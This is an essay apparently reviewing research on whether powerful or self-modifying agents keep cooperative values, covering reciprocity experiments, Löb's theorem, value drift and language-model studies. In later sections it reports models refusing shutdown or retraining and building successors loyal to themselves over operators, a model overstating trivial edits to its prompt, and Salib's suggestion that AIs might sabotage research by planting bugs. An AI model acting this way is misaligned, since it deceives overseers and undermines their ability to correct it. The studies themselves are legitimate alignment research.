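Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that our ancestors could never be sure they wouldn't meet someone again. Someone who mistakes a lasting relationship for a single encounter loses all the later exchanges, which is usually a much bigger loss than one favour wasted on a person they never see again. Selection should therefore favour people who are generous even when they probably won't meet the other person again.

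A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that in each round a player can give up *c* to bring the partner *b*. The partner cooperates at first and afterwards copies whatever the player did last, a strategy called tit-for-tat. The player thinks there is a probability *p* that they will meet for *n* rounds on average, and otherwise they will meet once. Cooperating then beats defecting (always withholding help) when

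p × (n − 1) × (b − c) > c

If *b* is 3, *c* is 1 and *n* is 10, cooperating is better whenever *p* is above 1/18, or about 6 percent. So a player who is 90 percent sure of never seeing a cooperative partner again should still cooperate.

Delton and colleagues simulated the evolution of strategies among 500 agents over 10,000 generations, with no benefit from reputation. Each agent got an imperfect clue about whether its encounter would be repeated. With the same *b* and *c*, when agents who believed an encounter was unique were wrong 16 percent of the time, they evolved to cooperate in 87 percent of those encounters if repeated relationships lasted five rounds on average, and in 96 percent if they lasted ten. With better clues, the belief was wrong only 7 percent of the time, and agents who held it still cooperated 47 percent of the time when repeated relationships averaged ten rounds.

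The researchers ran two versions, and the difference between them matters for an agent that becomes powerful. In the version behind these numbers, agents formed accurate beliefs and selection changed their motives. They concluded that they would probably not meet the partner again and were generous anyway. In the other version, the motives were fixed. Agents always defected if they believed an encounter was one-time, and selection changed how much evidence they needed before believing it. These agents cooperated in about 60 percent of one-time encounters because they weren't convinced the encounters were one-time.

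The second kind of agent would stop cooperating, without any change to its values, once it was certain that a partner could never matter to it again. The first kind could be just as certain and stay generous until it edited its motives or found something it wanted more. Delton and colleagues think selection may have shaped both beliefs and motives in humans. They describe generosity as possibly "a bedrock feature of human nature", which fits the first kind much better than the second.

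Critics doubt that the model explains human generosity at all. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, points out that the simulated agents could only play tit-for-tat or always defect. Repeated games allow many other stable patterns, including ones in which nobody helps a stranger first. When he let other strategies compete in the same model, cooperation in one-shot encounters could almost disappear. He thinks selection gave us a tendency to learn the norms of whatever group we live in. Delton and Krasnow (2014) reply that the explanation doesn't need this complexity, because people who may never see a stranger again still lose much less by being kind than by wrongly assuming they won't meet again.

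Zimmermann and Efferson object on different grounds. They find that once the model specifies the agents' psychology, selection produces the same behaviour as an unbiased rational calculation. Cooperating in an encounter that probably won't be repeated would then be a sensible bet and wouldn't require an evolved bias towards generosity. *Super-additive cooperation*, a paper from the University of Lausanne, adds that once agents can choose how much to give, neither repeated encounters nor competition between groups reliably supports such cooperation by itself.

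Whether an agent that no longer needs anyone would stay generous depends on which account of its generosity is right. If it gives because it might get something in return, it would stop once a return became too unlikely. If it learned generosity from its group, whether it keeps giving depends largely on whether it still cares about the group's norms when the group can't enforce them. Only an evolved motive of the kind in the first simulation would persist on its own, and the dictator games don't show how much of human giving comes from such a motive.

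### Giving one side more power

The responder in an ultimatum game can veto an offer, while the recipient in a dictator game has no say. Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless*, used a modified ultimatum game to study what happens in between. For example, a recipient with a little power might be able to destroy only a tenth of the money by refusing an offer, instead of all of it, which could annoy the person making the offer but wouldn't hurt him much.

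Offers fell as the balance of power moved towards the person dividing the money, but rose again when recipients had no power at all. Handgraaf and colleagues attribute the rise to dividers seeing the situation differently and feeling socially responsible for a powerless recipient. Recipients didn't expect this and preferred having some power to having none. The result is compatible with the lower average offer in dictator games, because powerless recipients can get more than those with a little power and still get less than those with a full veto.

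Another experiment changed the payoffs of the ultimatum game to favour the proposer, the responder or neither. Offers and acceptance rates shifted with bargaining power, but participants' donations, the researchers' measure of concern for others, did not. So people with more bargaining power may demand more without caring any less about others.

DeCelles and colleagues (2012) tested whether power affects everyone alike. They measured moral identity, which is how central being caring, fair and honest is to someone's view of themselves. Some participants then wrote about a time when they had power, others wrote about an ordinary day, and all of them could take from a shared pool. Thinking about power led people with a weak moral identity to take more and people with a strong one to take less. However, writing about power is very different from having it, and psychologists have failed to reproduce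 many other results that rely on brief reminders of this kind.

Bendahan and colleagues (2015) gave leaders actual power to decide what they and their followers would be paid. Leaders could choose options that raised their own earnings but reduced the group's total. Those with more followers or more options made more of these selfish choices. People who scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but power still affected them as the game went on.

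Suppose Ben inherits a fleet of boats and stops sharing fish with Ann. He may never have cared about her, and his new wealth only revealed that. The same may be true of the dictators who gave nothing, and of the people with a weak moral identity who took more when they thought about power. Or Ben may have cared about Ann at first, and having power gradually made him stop. The best evidence for this second explanation is the honest leaders who gradually behaved worse, though they may have cared about others as much as ever and grown used to letting money outweigh that concern.

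Or Ben may keep all his values but act on a different one. When he needed Ann's boat, he thought about what was a fair return for it. Now he might bargain hard if he sees her as a rival who could cause him a little trouble, or look after her if he sees her as someone who depends on him. Handgraaf and colleagues' results fit this explanation best. But people can act on a sense of responsibility only if they have one, and the allocators had acquired theirs over a lifetime among people who could reward or punish them.

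Following the same people for longer would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could measure how much each person gives anonymously, put half of them in charge of other people's pay for a year, and measure everyone's anonymous giving again when the year ends and a year after that. If those who abused their power had given nothing before they had it, power probably just revealed the values they already had. If people who used to give had stopped, and still gave nothing a year after stepping down, power would have changed what they valued.

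The existing experiments are much smaller than this. The sums are often only a few dollars or euros, and the power usually ends with the session. A dictator who keeps all ten euros still needs his employer, his friends and the bus driver afterward, and he can't edit his conscience. Feeling responsible for a stranger for ten minutes costs him a few euros at most. An agent with permanent power would feel the same pull every day, would give up much more by acting on it, and would have as long as it liked to decide whether to keep feeling it.

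## Whether an agent can preserve its values through self-modification

A strong agent that, on reflection, wants to go on caring about its partners could still lose that concern by accident when it rewrites itself. Everitt and colleagues' theorem that a realistic agent's rewrites are harmless covers only agents that choose perfectly and foresee the effects of every change. In practice, an agent would have to trust a successor cleverer than itself, would sometimes make mistakes, and might come to describe the world using concepts that its old values don't cover.

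### Proving that a successor is safe

A very cautious agent might refuse to build a successor until it has proved that the successor will behave well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it, so that it repeats from one version to the next.

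Say that the agent reasons in a formal system T, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, which here means that it doesn't rob the agent's partner. The agent would like to build a faster successor that follows the same rule, and it reasons like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
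2. So for every action the successor takes, there is a proof in T that the action is safe.
3. Whatever T proves about safety is true.
4. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can't justify Step 3, because it would have to prove the step in T. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that a system like T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. If the agent could prove Step 3 for every action, T would therefore prove every action safe, including emptying its partner's store, and the agent's caution would not rule anything out.

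Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then P", and assume that T can prove "if T proves P, then P". T can then carry out this reasoning:

1. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves that it proves S.
2. Since S amounts to "if T proves S, then P", T can combine these two results and prove P.
3. By the assumption, P is true.
4. So if T proves S, then P. But that is S itself, so T has now proved S.
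5. Since T has proved S, P follows.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem to knowledge and belief. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics in which an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it, and knows whatever follows from it. Those assumptions play the same role as the steps above, so the logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

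The agent could instead check each of the successor's actions, but then it would have to do all of the successor's thinking. It could also add to T the axiom that T is reliable, and use the stronger system to approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor could only approve a successor of its own that reasons in a system weaker than T. An agent that planned a thousand rewrites would have to start with a thousand such axioms and would lose one with each rewrite.

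Another remedy is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting it prove theorems but not act, or letting a machine rewrite only certain parts of its code. An agent could then hand over the design of better ships but keep every decision about how to treat its partners. The limits that make this safer also remove much of the benefit of having a cleverer successor.

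The agent's environment can also make the problem easier. Fallenstein and Soares had already proved that some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove certain convenient facts about their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014), Soares builds on this proof and shows that one such environment is a causal graph (a diagram of what influences what) with a particular structure.

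Most agents don't need proof before they act, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this with what they call sketches of tiling theorems. Their agents are updateless, which means they follow the policy that was best in advance, like the hitchhiker who pays once in town. The researchers assume that outcomes depend only on what an agent does, not on how it thinks. Under that assumption, an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could do the same things without the rewrite.

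Partners can make this assumption false, and also the similar one in Everitt and colleagues' proof. If Ann would lend her boat only to someone who is fond of her, Ben has a reason to change how he thinks, even if he would share the catch just as reliably without being fond of her.

No realistic agent can choose its response to every possible situation at once, and an agent that decides one step at a time can make choices that together leave it worse off. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability *q* to pressing red on the other occasion, the expected payoff is 5*q* dollars for red and 10(1 − *q*) dollars for green. Whenever *q* is above two thirds, it will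 press red both times and get $5 instead of $10. It would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that coordinates its choices better.

One of their theorems covers agents that decide step by step, but it assumes that these agents never face such traps, an assumption the researchers call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try weaker assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to misjudge its own later choices slightly. This error carries over into the result without growing, but it has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

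Löb's theorem doesn't imply that agents will lose their values. An agent that insisted on proof that a rewrite would preserve its values would refuse most rewrites and keep its concern for its partners unchanged. An agent that accepted a high probability instead would run a small risk of losing that concern with each rewrite. If each rewrite had a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the concern, independently of the others, the concern would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

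### Small mistakes that grow

That calculation treats each rewrite as a separate gamble. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that a single small mistake can be enough. They took Everitt and colleagues' model and gave the agent four kinds of limitation, the first three with a maximum size ε:

- An imperfect optimizer may choose an option whose total expected value is up to ε below the best.
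- A misaligned agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An ignorant agent is wrong by up to ε about the probabilities of what it will observe next.
- An impatient agent discounts the future more steeply than it should.

If the agent can rewrite itself, imperfect optimization can cause losses that grow exponentially over time. The other three limitations can't cause this exponential growth if the agent optimizes perfectly.

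A case modeled on the one in their proof shows why. Suppose each day is worth 1 to an agent if it deals fairly with its partner and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent gives each day 0.9 times the weight of the day before. Dealing fairly every day, forever, is then worth 10. The agent is a slightly imperfect optimizer with an ε of 0.1, or one percent of that total.

On the first day, it sets up a chain of successors that will deal fairly up to and including day 44 and never again. Seen from day 1, this loses

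0.9⁴⁴ + 0.9⁴⁵ + 0.9⁴⁶ + … = 0.9⁴⁴ / 0.1 ≈ 0.097

The loss is below 0.1, so the mistake is within the agent's limits. But measured on day 45 by the original utility function, the loss from then on is 10, the maximum possible.

In general, the expected loss looking ahead from step *t* can be as high as the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or at least close to it. With these numbers, the limit rises as follows:

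| Day | Most the agent can lose from that day on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10.00 |

The growth comes from discounting. On day 1, the agent gives a loss on day 45 about one percent of the weight it gives the same loss that day, so a small tolerance on day 1 allows a disastrous loss later. An equally imperfect agent that couldn't rewrite itself would still be within 0.1 of the best on day 45, because it would still choose by the same standard. An agent that discounts less is safe for longer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same one percent tolerance, the collapse can't come before day 460.

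Suppose an agent optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function. Fair dealing is really worth 1 a day and unfair dealing 0.98, but the agent rates both at 0.99. It may deal unfairly every day, losing 0.02 each time and a discounted total of 0.2 over the whole future. On day 45, its discounted loss from then on is still 0.2. The agent protects its slightly wrong function perfectly, so it would reject any successor that did worse by it.

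Errors of knowledge can still do more damage at first. For an agent whose probabilities are wrong by up to one percent, the paper's formula limits the loss to about 1.65 out of 10. That limit stays constant, while the imperfect optimizer's limit starts at 0.1 on day 1 and passes 1.65 before day 31.

Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent and that it can rewrite itself however it likes. An agent that cares so little about later days has lost almost nothing, judged by its own preferences on day 1. But its partner, who has to live through day 45, has no reason to discount that day in the same way.

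Knowing about the problem might not help. The researchers wonder whether an agent aware of its own limits would be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but note that the agent's reasoning about those limits would be subject to the same errors.

### Deciding what counts as a partner

An agent that copies its values without error can also end up with different ones, because the things it valued have no exact counterpart in its new picture of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists and how those things behave. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, leaving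 it unable to tell which states of that model it wants.

The argument that agents protect their final goals doesn't explain how an agent should translate its goal into a new model of the world. The agent can't use its old utility function to compare possible translations until it knows how that function applies to the new model.

De Blanc proposes that the agent translate its values by looking for a map from each state in the new model to states in the old one, and a second map going back. It chooses maps that let either model reproduce the other's predictions about the results of actions and what the agent will see. It then values each new state according to the old states that correspond to it.

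He tried this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the positions in between look the same. It then discovers that there are five positions. A computer search, run ten times, found a best map that matches the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and splits the new middle position about evenly between the two old inner ones. So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

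The result would have been less tidy if the agent's goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, worth 1. With the same map, the second position in the new corridor would be worth 1, but the third would be worth about 0.5, although the agent never wanted anything like it. The right-hand end translated well because the agent could recognize it by sight, but goals that depend on less obvious distinctions can change in translation.

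Cooperative values depend on many such distinctions. The agent with 100 units and a *w* of 2 scores 110 when it leaves 10 units to its partner. Suppose its new model describes people as patterns of information, and it runs a detailed simulation of its partner on its own machines. If the simulation counts as the partner, the agent can give the 10 units to the simulation and still score 110. The human partner would then get nothing, and an inspector who checked *w* would not detect the change because *w* would still be 2.

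The meanings of "harm" and "agreement" could change in the same way. An agent might avoid harm by never acting against what its partner wants, and later learn to model wants as brain states it can alter. Making its partner want less would then count as harmless. The agent might also start to treat an accurate prediction that its partner would agree as actual agreement. It could still sincerely describe itself as dealing fairly and harming nobody.

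One way to avoid the problem is to define a goal entirely by what the agent perceives, since its senses stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent may then manipulate its sensory signals instead of changing the world. For example, an agent that wanted only to see its partner smile might look at a photograph of the partner smiling instead of making the partner smile.

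People have been through changes like this without much harm to their friendships. Someone who stops believing in souls and starts believing in neurons usually goes on loving the same people, perhaps because the same bodies count as people under both views. De Blanc suggests studying how humans manage this. But a strong agent might be able to copy, merge or rewrite minds, and then its old concept of a partner would give little guidance. De Blanc also admits that his own method is improvised, works only for a limited class of models, and needs too much computation for large ones.

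An agent that cared about its partners could ask them whether feeding a simulation was a substitute for feeding them. If they said no, it would have evidence about what its old value referred to. But it would have to ask before it changed what counted as a partner, because afterwards it might count the simulation as a partner and ask that instead.

### Whether the danger would put an agent off

If rewriting is so risky, an agent that cares about its values might prefer not to improve itself at all. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. An AI that creates a more capable AI faces the same danger that people fear from powerful AI, which is that the new system might have conflicting goals and be able to get its way.

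In his example, trainers reward an AI for making paperclips, but it learns to value bending metal. The AI then trains a more capable successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting makes paperclips more efficiently, and learns to value casting. It is an improvement by the trainers' measure, but it will compete for metal with the first AI, which wanted the metal bent. Copying the reward function doesn't prevent this, because the learned goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody, including the AI, knows how to read.

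Exact copies of an agent would have the same learned goals, but Salib thinks those goals will often refer to the agent itself. If an AI wants to maximize the amount of metal it bends, its copy will want to maximize the amount the copy bends, so the two become rivals. This problem is smaller for an agent that cares about others. If Ben wants Ann to have enough to eat, a copy of Ben wants the same thing, and the two can work together.

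Salib's forecast depends on an AI being able to see the risk of improving itself before it can do so, and being able to improve itself before it can give the improved version the goals it wants. He expects this order because an AI needs some grasp of its own goals to improve itself deliberately, and that grasp is enough to see the risk. There are also far more ways to build a capable successor than to build one that also has the right goals. So he predicts that progress would level off at around human ability, at least if the AIs had their way, until they or we learned how to pass on goals reliably.

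But an agent that can't guarantee its successor's values may still have good reason to upgrade. Suppose an upgrade would triple both what the agent with 100 units has and what it can give. If its values survived, it would keep 270 units and leave its partner 30, for a score of 270 + 60 = 330, compared with 110 now. If they didn't, a successor with unrelated aims would take everything, for a score of 0. The agent should accept the upgrade if the chance that its values survive is above one in three.

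The argument gives even less protection to the agent's cooperative values. Suppose the upgrade is certain to remove only the agent's concern for its partner. The successor would keep all 300 units, which the agent scores at 300 by its present values, so the agent accepts the upgrade. It would refuse only if its *w* were above 21. An agent that values many things may therefore refuse an upgrade that endangers all of them but accept one that endangers only its concern for its partner.

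Competition can make waiting the worse choice. If the chance of success is only one in five, the upgrade is worth 66 and the agent should wait. But suppose a rival that upgrades will take everything unless the agent upgrades too. If the rival upgrades with probability *r*, waiting is worth 110(1 − *r*), which is less than 66 once *r* is above 0.4. Two agents in this position would both do better if both waited, but each has reason to wait only if it trusts the other to do the same.

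Salib thinks AIs might manage this better than people do, because there may be few of them at first and they could show each other their code. He concedes that the code would have to be comprehensible. That is a serious problem for his argument, because his AIs hold back out of an inability to read learned goals well enough to pass them on. An agent that can't read its own goals will struggle to read a rival's, though exact copies could still predict one another to some degree.

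People also compete with existing AI systems, since they can keep building stronger ones regardless of what the existing systems prefer. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage such research by corrupting data or planting bugs. An agent that did this to protect its concern for people would be deceiving them.

Salib judged that GPT-4 could readily explain the risk but was not yet very good at machine learning research. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) describes language models that routinely train on data they generated and rewrite the software that lets them act as agents. This shows that systems can take part in changing themselves before anyone knows how to guarantee what they will value afterwards. It doesn't refute Salib, because the models generally make these changes at developers' request, and his argument concerns agents pursuing their own goals.

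### Changes an agent can check

Many improvements leave an agent's values alone. For example, it can replace a slow method of sorting a list with a fast one and prove that both always give the same answer. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the agent only has to check one piece of code, not trust everything a successor might conclude. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, though he warns that a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. An agent could become much stronger through changes like these, so his argument gives a better reason to expect it to avoid retraining than to stop improving.

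Changes that improve an agent's judgement are harder to check, because the agent can't list the right answers in advance. It could test a successor's behaviour instead, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that, among coding agents that edit their own code, an agent's score on a programming benchmark was a poor guide to how well it would go on to improve itself. Values may be no easier to test this way. In the example of the imperfect optimizer, a partner who watched the agent for 44 days would see only fair dealing. To learn how it would act on day 45, the partner would have to examine the successors the agent had already chosen.

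## What language models do when they can rewrite themselves or shape a successor

Researchers can already observe simple forms of self-modification in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what a model writes. Nobody knows how to edit these weights to change one of the model's values without changing the others. It is much easier to let a model rewrite its plain-language instructions, or to ask what it would do if it could design its successor.

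### Models that write their own instructions

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt and the tools to write their own. Each model drafted a prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, discarded it or declared that it had finished. If it adopted the draft, it wrote a handover note to the new version, which started the next round.

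The models worked under three instructions. The first set no goal and allowed the model to do nothing. The second told the model to make itself happier, and specified that this meant the model's happiness, not the user's. The third told the model to create a better version of itself and let it decide what "better" meant. Stroganov ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for 54 runs in all, and normally ended a run after 20 rounds.

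Stroganov then used a language model to classify the values in the first and last prompts of every run. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs. Helpfulness did too, except with GPT-4o, where it appeared in only four. No model wrote itself a value that favoured deception, manipulation or seeking power.

Of the three values that all the models shared, only honesty is clearly cooperative. It appeared in the first prompts, so the models didn't arrive at it through many rounds of reflection. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without letting them rewrite anything. Each model's self-written prompts resembled its own answers more than they resembled any other model's answers. The models seem mostly to have written down values they already had from training.

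In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped words about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that it had used in an earlier prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trying to make itself happier, cut a prompt of 371 words down to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The word "together" suggests a partner, but the prompt no longer mentions helping anyone. The model's values may not have changed, because it had concluded that it didn't need instructions for carrying them out.

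### When a model stops

The models differed most in whether they ever decided that they had finished:

| Model | Runs it chose to end | Share of its drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% |

The instruction also affected how often models chose to stop. They did so in 15 of 18 runs when given no goal, in 9 of 18 when told to try to be happier, and in 7 of 18 when told to try to be better.

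Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped after one to three versions, saying that its tests had turned up no clear failures. This doesn't show that it had reached reflective equilibrium, because it had checked only whether its prompt worked, a much smaller task than examining its values for conflicts.

A model can also keep revising without making substantive changes. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and it still didn't stop. At round 50, the model had kept the same eight sections and swapped some of the words, such as "Adaptive" for "Dynamic", but its output described this as a significant advance in empathy and cultural insight.

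Stroganov tested whether such changes made any difference by generating new answers under the old and new prompts and having the same model pick the better one without knowing which was which. GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from its older prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons and the answer from its newer one in only 3, so it had approved changes that made it worse by its own judgement. These are ordinary evaluation mistakes, but in theory such small errors can compound when an agent keeps rewriting itself.

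### How the prompts describe people

Stroganov counted 2,131 different sentences in the prompts that mentioned a user and only 187 that mentioned humans, people or humanity. The prompts most often described the user as someone whose requests the model should understand and meet.

The role that the prompts gave humans, if any, varied by model. The two Claude models described them as partners with a right to make their own decisions. Grok-4 described humanity as the beneficiary of a mission to advance science and civilization. GPT-5.1 wrote about people it should protect from harm and stressed that it was not a person itself. GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro rarely gave humans any role.

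These differences would matter if a model acted on them after it became powerful. A person can be vulnerable, or entitled to make her own decisions, without being useful to the model. A duty to serve users might not cover someone who isn't a user, such as a farmer whose river the model wants to divert.

When the models tried to make themselves happier, many stopped mentioning the user. On average, 99 percent of a model's prompts mentioned the user when the goal was to become better, but only 31 percent did when the goal was to become happier. The drop may just reflect the instruction, which told the models to leave the user's happiness aside. The models also mentioned humans about as often under both goals, so the drop doesn't establish that models disregard others when they pursue their own good.

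Stroganov's results have limited bearing on what a self-modifying agent would do with its values. The companies that run these models may add hidden instructions and safety filters, so a model given an "empty" prompt may not have started from nothing. The prompt is also only one part of the system. A model that deleted the word "honest" from its prompt would still have the same weights, including any honesty it had learned in training. Stroganov measured values by what the prompts said, not by how the models behaved. Each model also had three runs under each instruction, so one different outcome would change its stopping rate under that instruction by 33 percentage points.

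### Coding agents with a benevolent instruction

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, measured what agents achieved with different values. They took four broad types of human value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and wrote a short statement of each. A coding agent built on Claude Opus 5 read one of these statements at the start of every session in which it tried to improve a program. Each run had 15 sessions, and the agent kept its code and notes between sessions but had no memory of its earlier conversations.

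The cooperative type is self-transcendence, or concern for the welfare of others. The agent's statement included instructions to work for the good of everyone affected, to give strangers as much weight as people it could picture, and to take no more than its share of a shared computer, even if nothing enforced the limit. Other agents read only a single sentence, which was that they had no inherent values.

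Liang and colleagues compared the final scores with a measure called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(a run with the value scores higher) − P(a run without it scores higher)

Across six tasks, δ for self-transcendence averaged −0.16. If there were no ties, a benevolent agent would therefore beat an agent with no values about 42 percent of the time. Results varied widely between tasks. The benevolent agent would win only about 6 percent of the time in the number puzzle 2048 (δ = −0.88), but about 78 percent of the time in a task about packing circles into a square (δ = +0.56).

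This is weak evidence that benevolence lowered the scores. The same statement also included instructions to write code that a person could follow and to avoid rules tuned to particular cases, and either instruction could lower a score without any benevolence. In the game 2048, agents also did worse than the no-values group after reading an irrelevant text about birdsong and afternoon light, though the gap was smaller.

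In a follow-up experiment, Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their values in every session. They used a single task, in which a program has to draw a net around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. With fixed values, the best and worst groups' average scores were about 60,000 points apart. When the agents could edit their values, the gap shrank to about 20,000. Agents that initially favored bold changes did worse than they had with fixed values, and agents that started out cautious did better. The benevolent agents' average fell from about 559,000 to 548,000, which could easily be chance.

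The revised statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task. Liang and colleagues don't report whether the benevolent agents kept their concern for strangers. An agent might have replaced it with advice about catching mackerel, or kept it and added the advice below. Either would fit the narrower gap in scores.

The agents also had little incentive to remove the concern, because benevolence didn't lower scores in this task. With fixed values, benevolent agents averaged about 559,000 points and agents with no values about 550,000. Repeating the experiment with 2048 would be more informative, since agents given the benevolent statement scored much lower there. Researchers could then read the revised statements to see whether the agents deleted the concern for strangers or only the awkward advice about code.

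### Models that identify with their values

Whether a model protects a value may depend on whether it regards the value as part of itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested this by training five openly available models on different accounts of what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, and others learned that they were a single running process, a family of related models, a goal or a set of preferences. The training examples contained no recommended actions or wishes to survive, and they didn't specify which goal or preferences the model had.

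Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposed to replace or permanently end one of these things, with no effect on how well the model did its job. They compared how often the trained and untrained models refused. They also asked what kind of successor the models would build:

| What the model learned that it was | Rise in refusals to change or end that thing | Would make its successor a continuation of itself |
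|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 45 points | 11% |
| Its running process | 52 points | 10% |
| Its model family | 27 points | 48% |
| Its goal | 8 points | 44% |
| Its preferences | 24 points | 43% |

Refusals fell in 14 of the 20 other combinations, so the models didn't simply become more resistant to every change. A model that identified with one thing often became more willing to let the maintainer change another. An agent might similarly let go of a kindness it didn't identify with, as Soares expects.

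The 24-point rise is weaker evidence than it first appears for Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their final goals. Their agent refuses a change to its goal because it wants what that goal favours, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill. Hao and Ho's training taught the models that they would become a different individual if their preferences changed, which gave them no new reason to want what those preferences favoured. A model that refuses change in order to remain the same individual would protect cruel preferences as readily as kind ones, and would lose its reason to refuse if it came to think of itself differently.

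Another of Hao and Ho's results is closer to Bostrom's view that a program may put keeping its goals ahead of its own survival. Models that identified with their preferences approved their own shutdown in 84 percent of answers when an identical system would replace them, but in only 13 percent when the replacement was unrelated. For the untrained models, the figures were 47 and 58 percent.

### Choosing a successor's values

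In the successor question, the models could make a more capable successor their own continuation, make it put their instructions above its human operator's, or make it follow the operator. The untrained models made it follow the operator in 96 percent of answers. Models that identified with their preferences did so in 41 percent, made the successor their continuation in 43 percent, and made it put their instructions first in 17 percent.

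In another scenario, the models could choose which account of "I" a successor's training would emphasize. Models that identified with their preferences favoured their own account in 67 percent of answers, and models that identified with their goal favoured theirs in 77 percent.

Hao and Ho also tested whether the models wanted to pass on their preferences or only the belief that a model is its preferences. They told each model that it was the last one with its preferences and that it could give its successor the same preferences or different ones. Models that identified with their preferences passed them on in 96 percent of answers, and the untrained models did so in 98 percent. Models therefore don't seem to need special training to want to pass on their preferences, at least when they give up nothing by doing so.

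The models answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and none controlled a real successor. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. Still, if a model with kind preferences acted on these answers, its kindness toward weaker partners would be more likely to reach its successors, but if its preferences were subtly wrong, the same tendency would make them harder for people to correct.

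In other experiments, some models have acted to protect their existing values from retraining, so there is some evidence beyond questionnaires that models can resist such correction.

An agent can cling to its values without having examined and endorsed them. In the constitution for Claude that it published in 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, hopes that Claude will examine the core values the document describes and endorse them as its own. The company acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's opinion of it, so Claude's endorsement is not strong evidence that the values are right. For the same reason, the endorsement wouldn't show that Claude would keep those values if it could gain by removing them.

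### Values that drift without a decision

A model's behavior can also change without the model or anyone else deciding that it should. Many agents built on language models improve by saving notes about what worked and reading them before the next task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent collect such notes from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Before the repairs, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With the new notes in view, it refused only 54.4 percent, even though its weights had not changed and the notes came from routine work rather than an attack.

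In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied a trained habit that no longer earned the most reward. They rewarded a small model for using a coding tool on mathematics problems, then gave it easy problems that it could usually solve without the tool. The model gained 1.2 points for a correct answer to an easy problem, but lost 0.7 points for using the tool or 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer therefore earned a net 0.5 points with the tool and 1.0 without it.

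Hard problems earned 5 points, so using the tool on them was worth giving up an extra 0.5 points if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. But as the number of easy problems in the model's record grew from zero to five, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3 to 17.2 percent. The model had applied a lesson from easy problems, where the tool wasn't worth using, to hard problems, where it might well have been.

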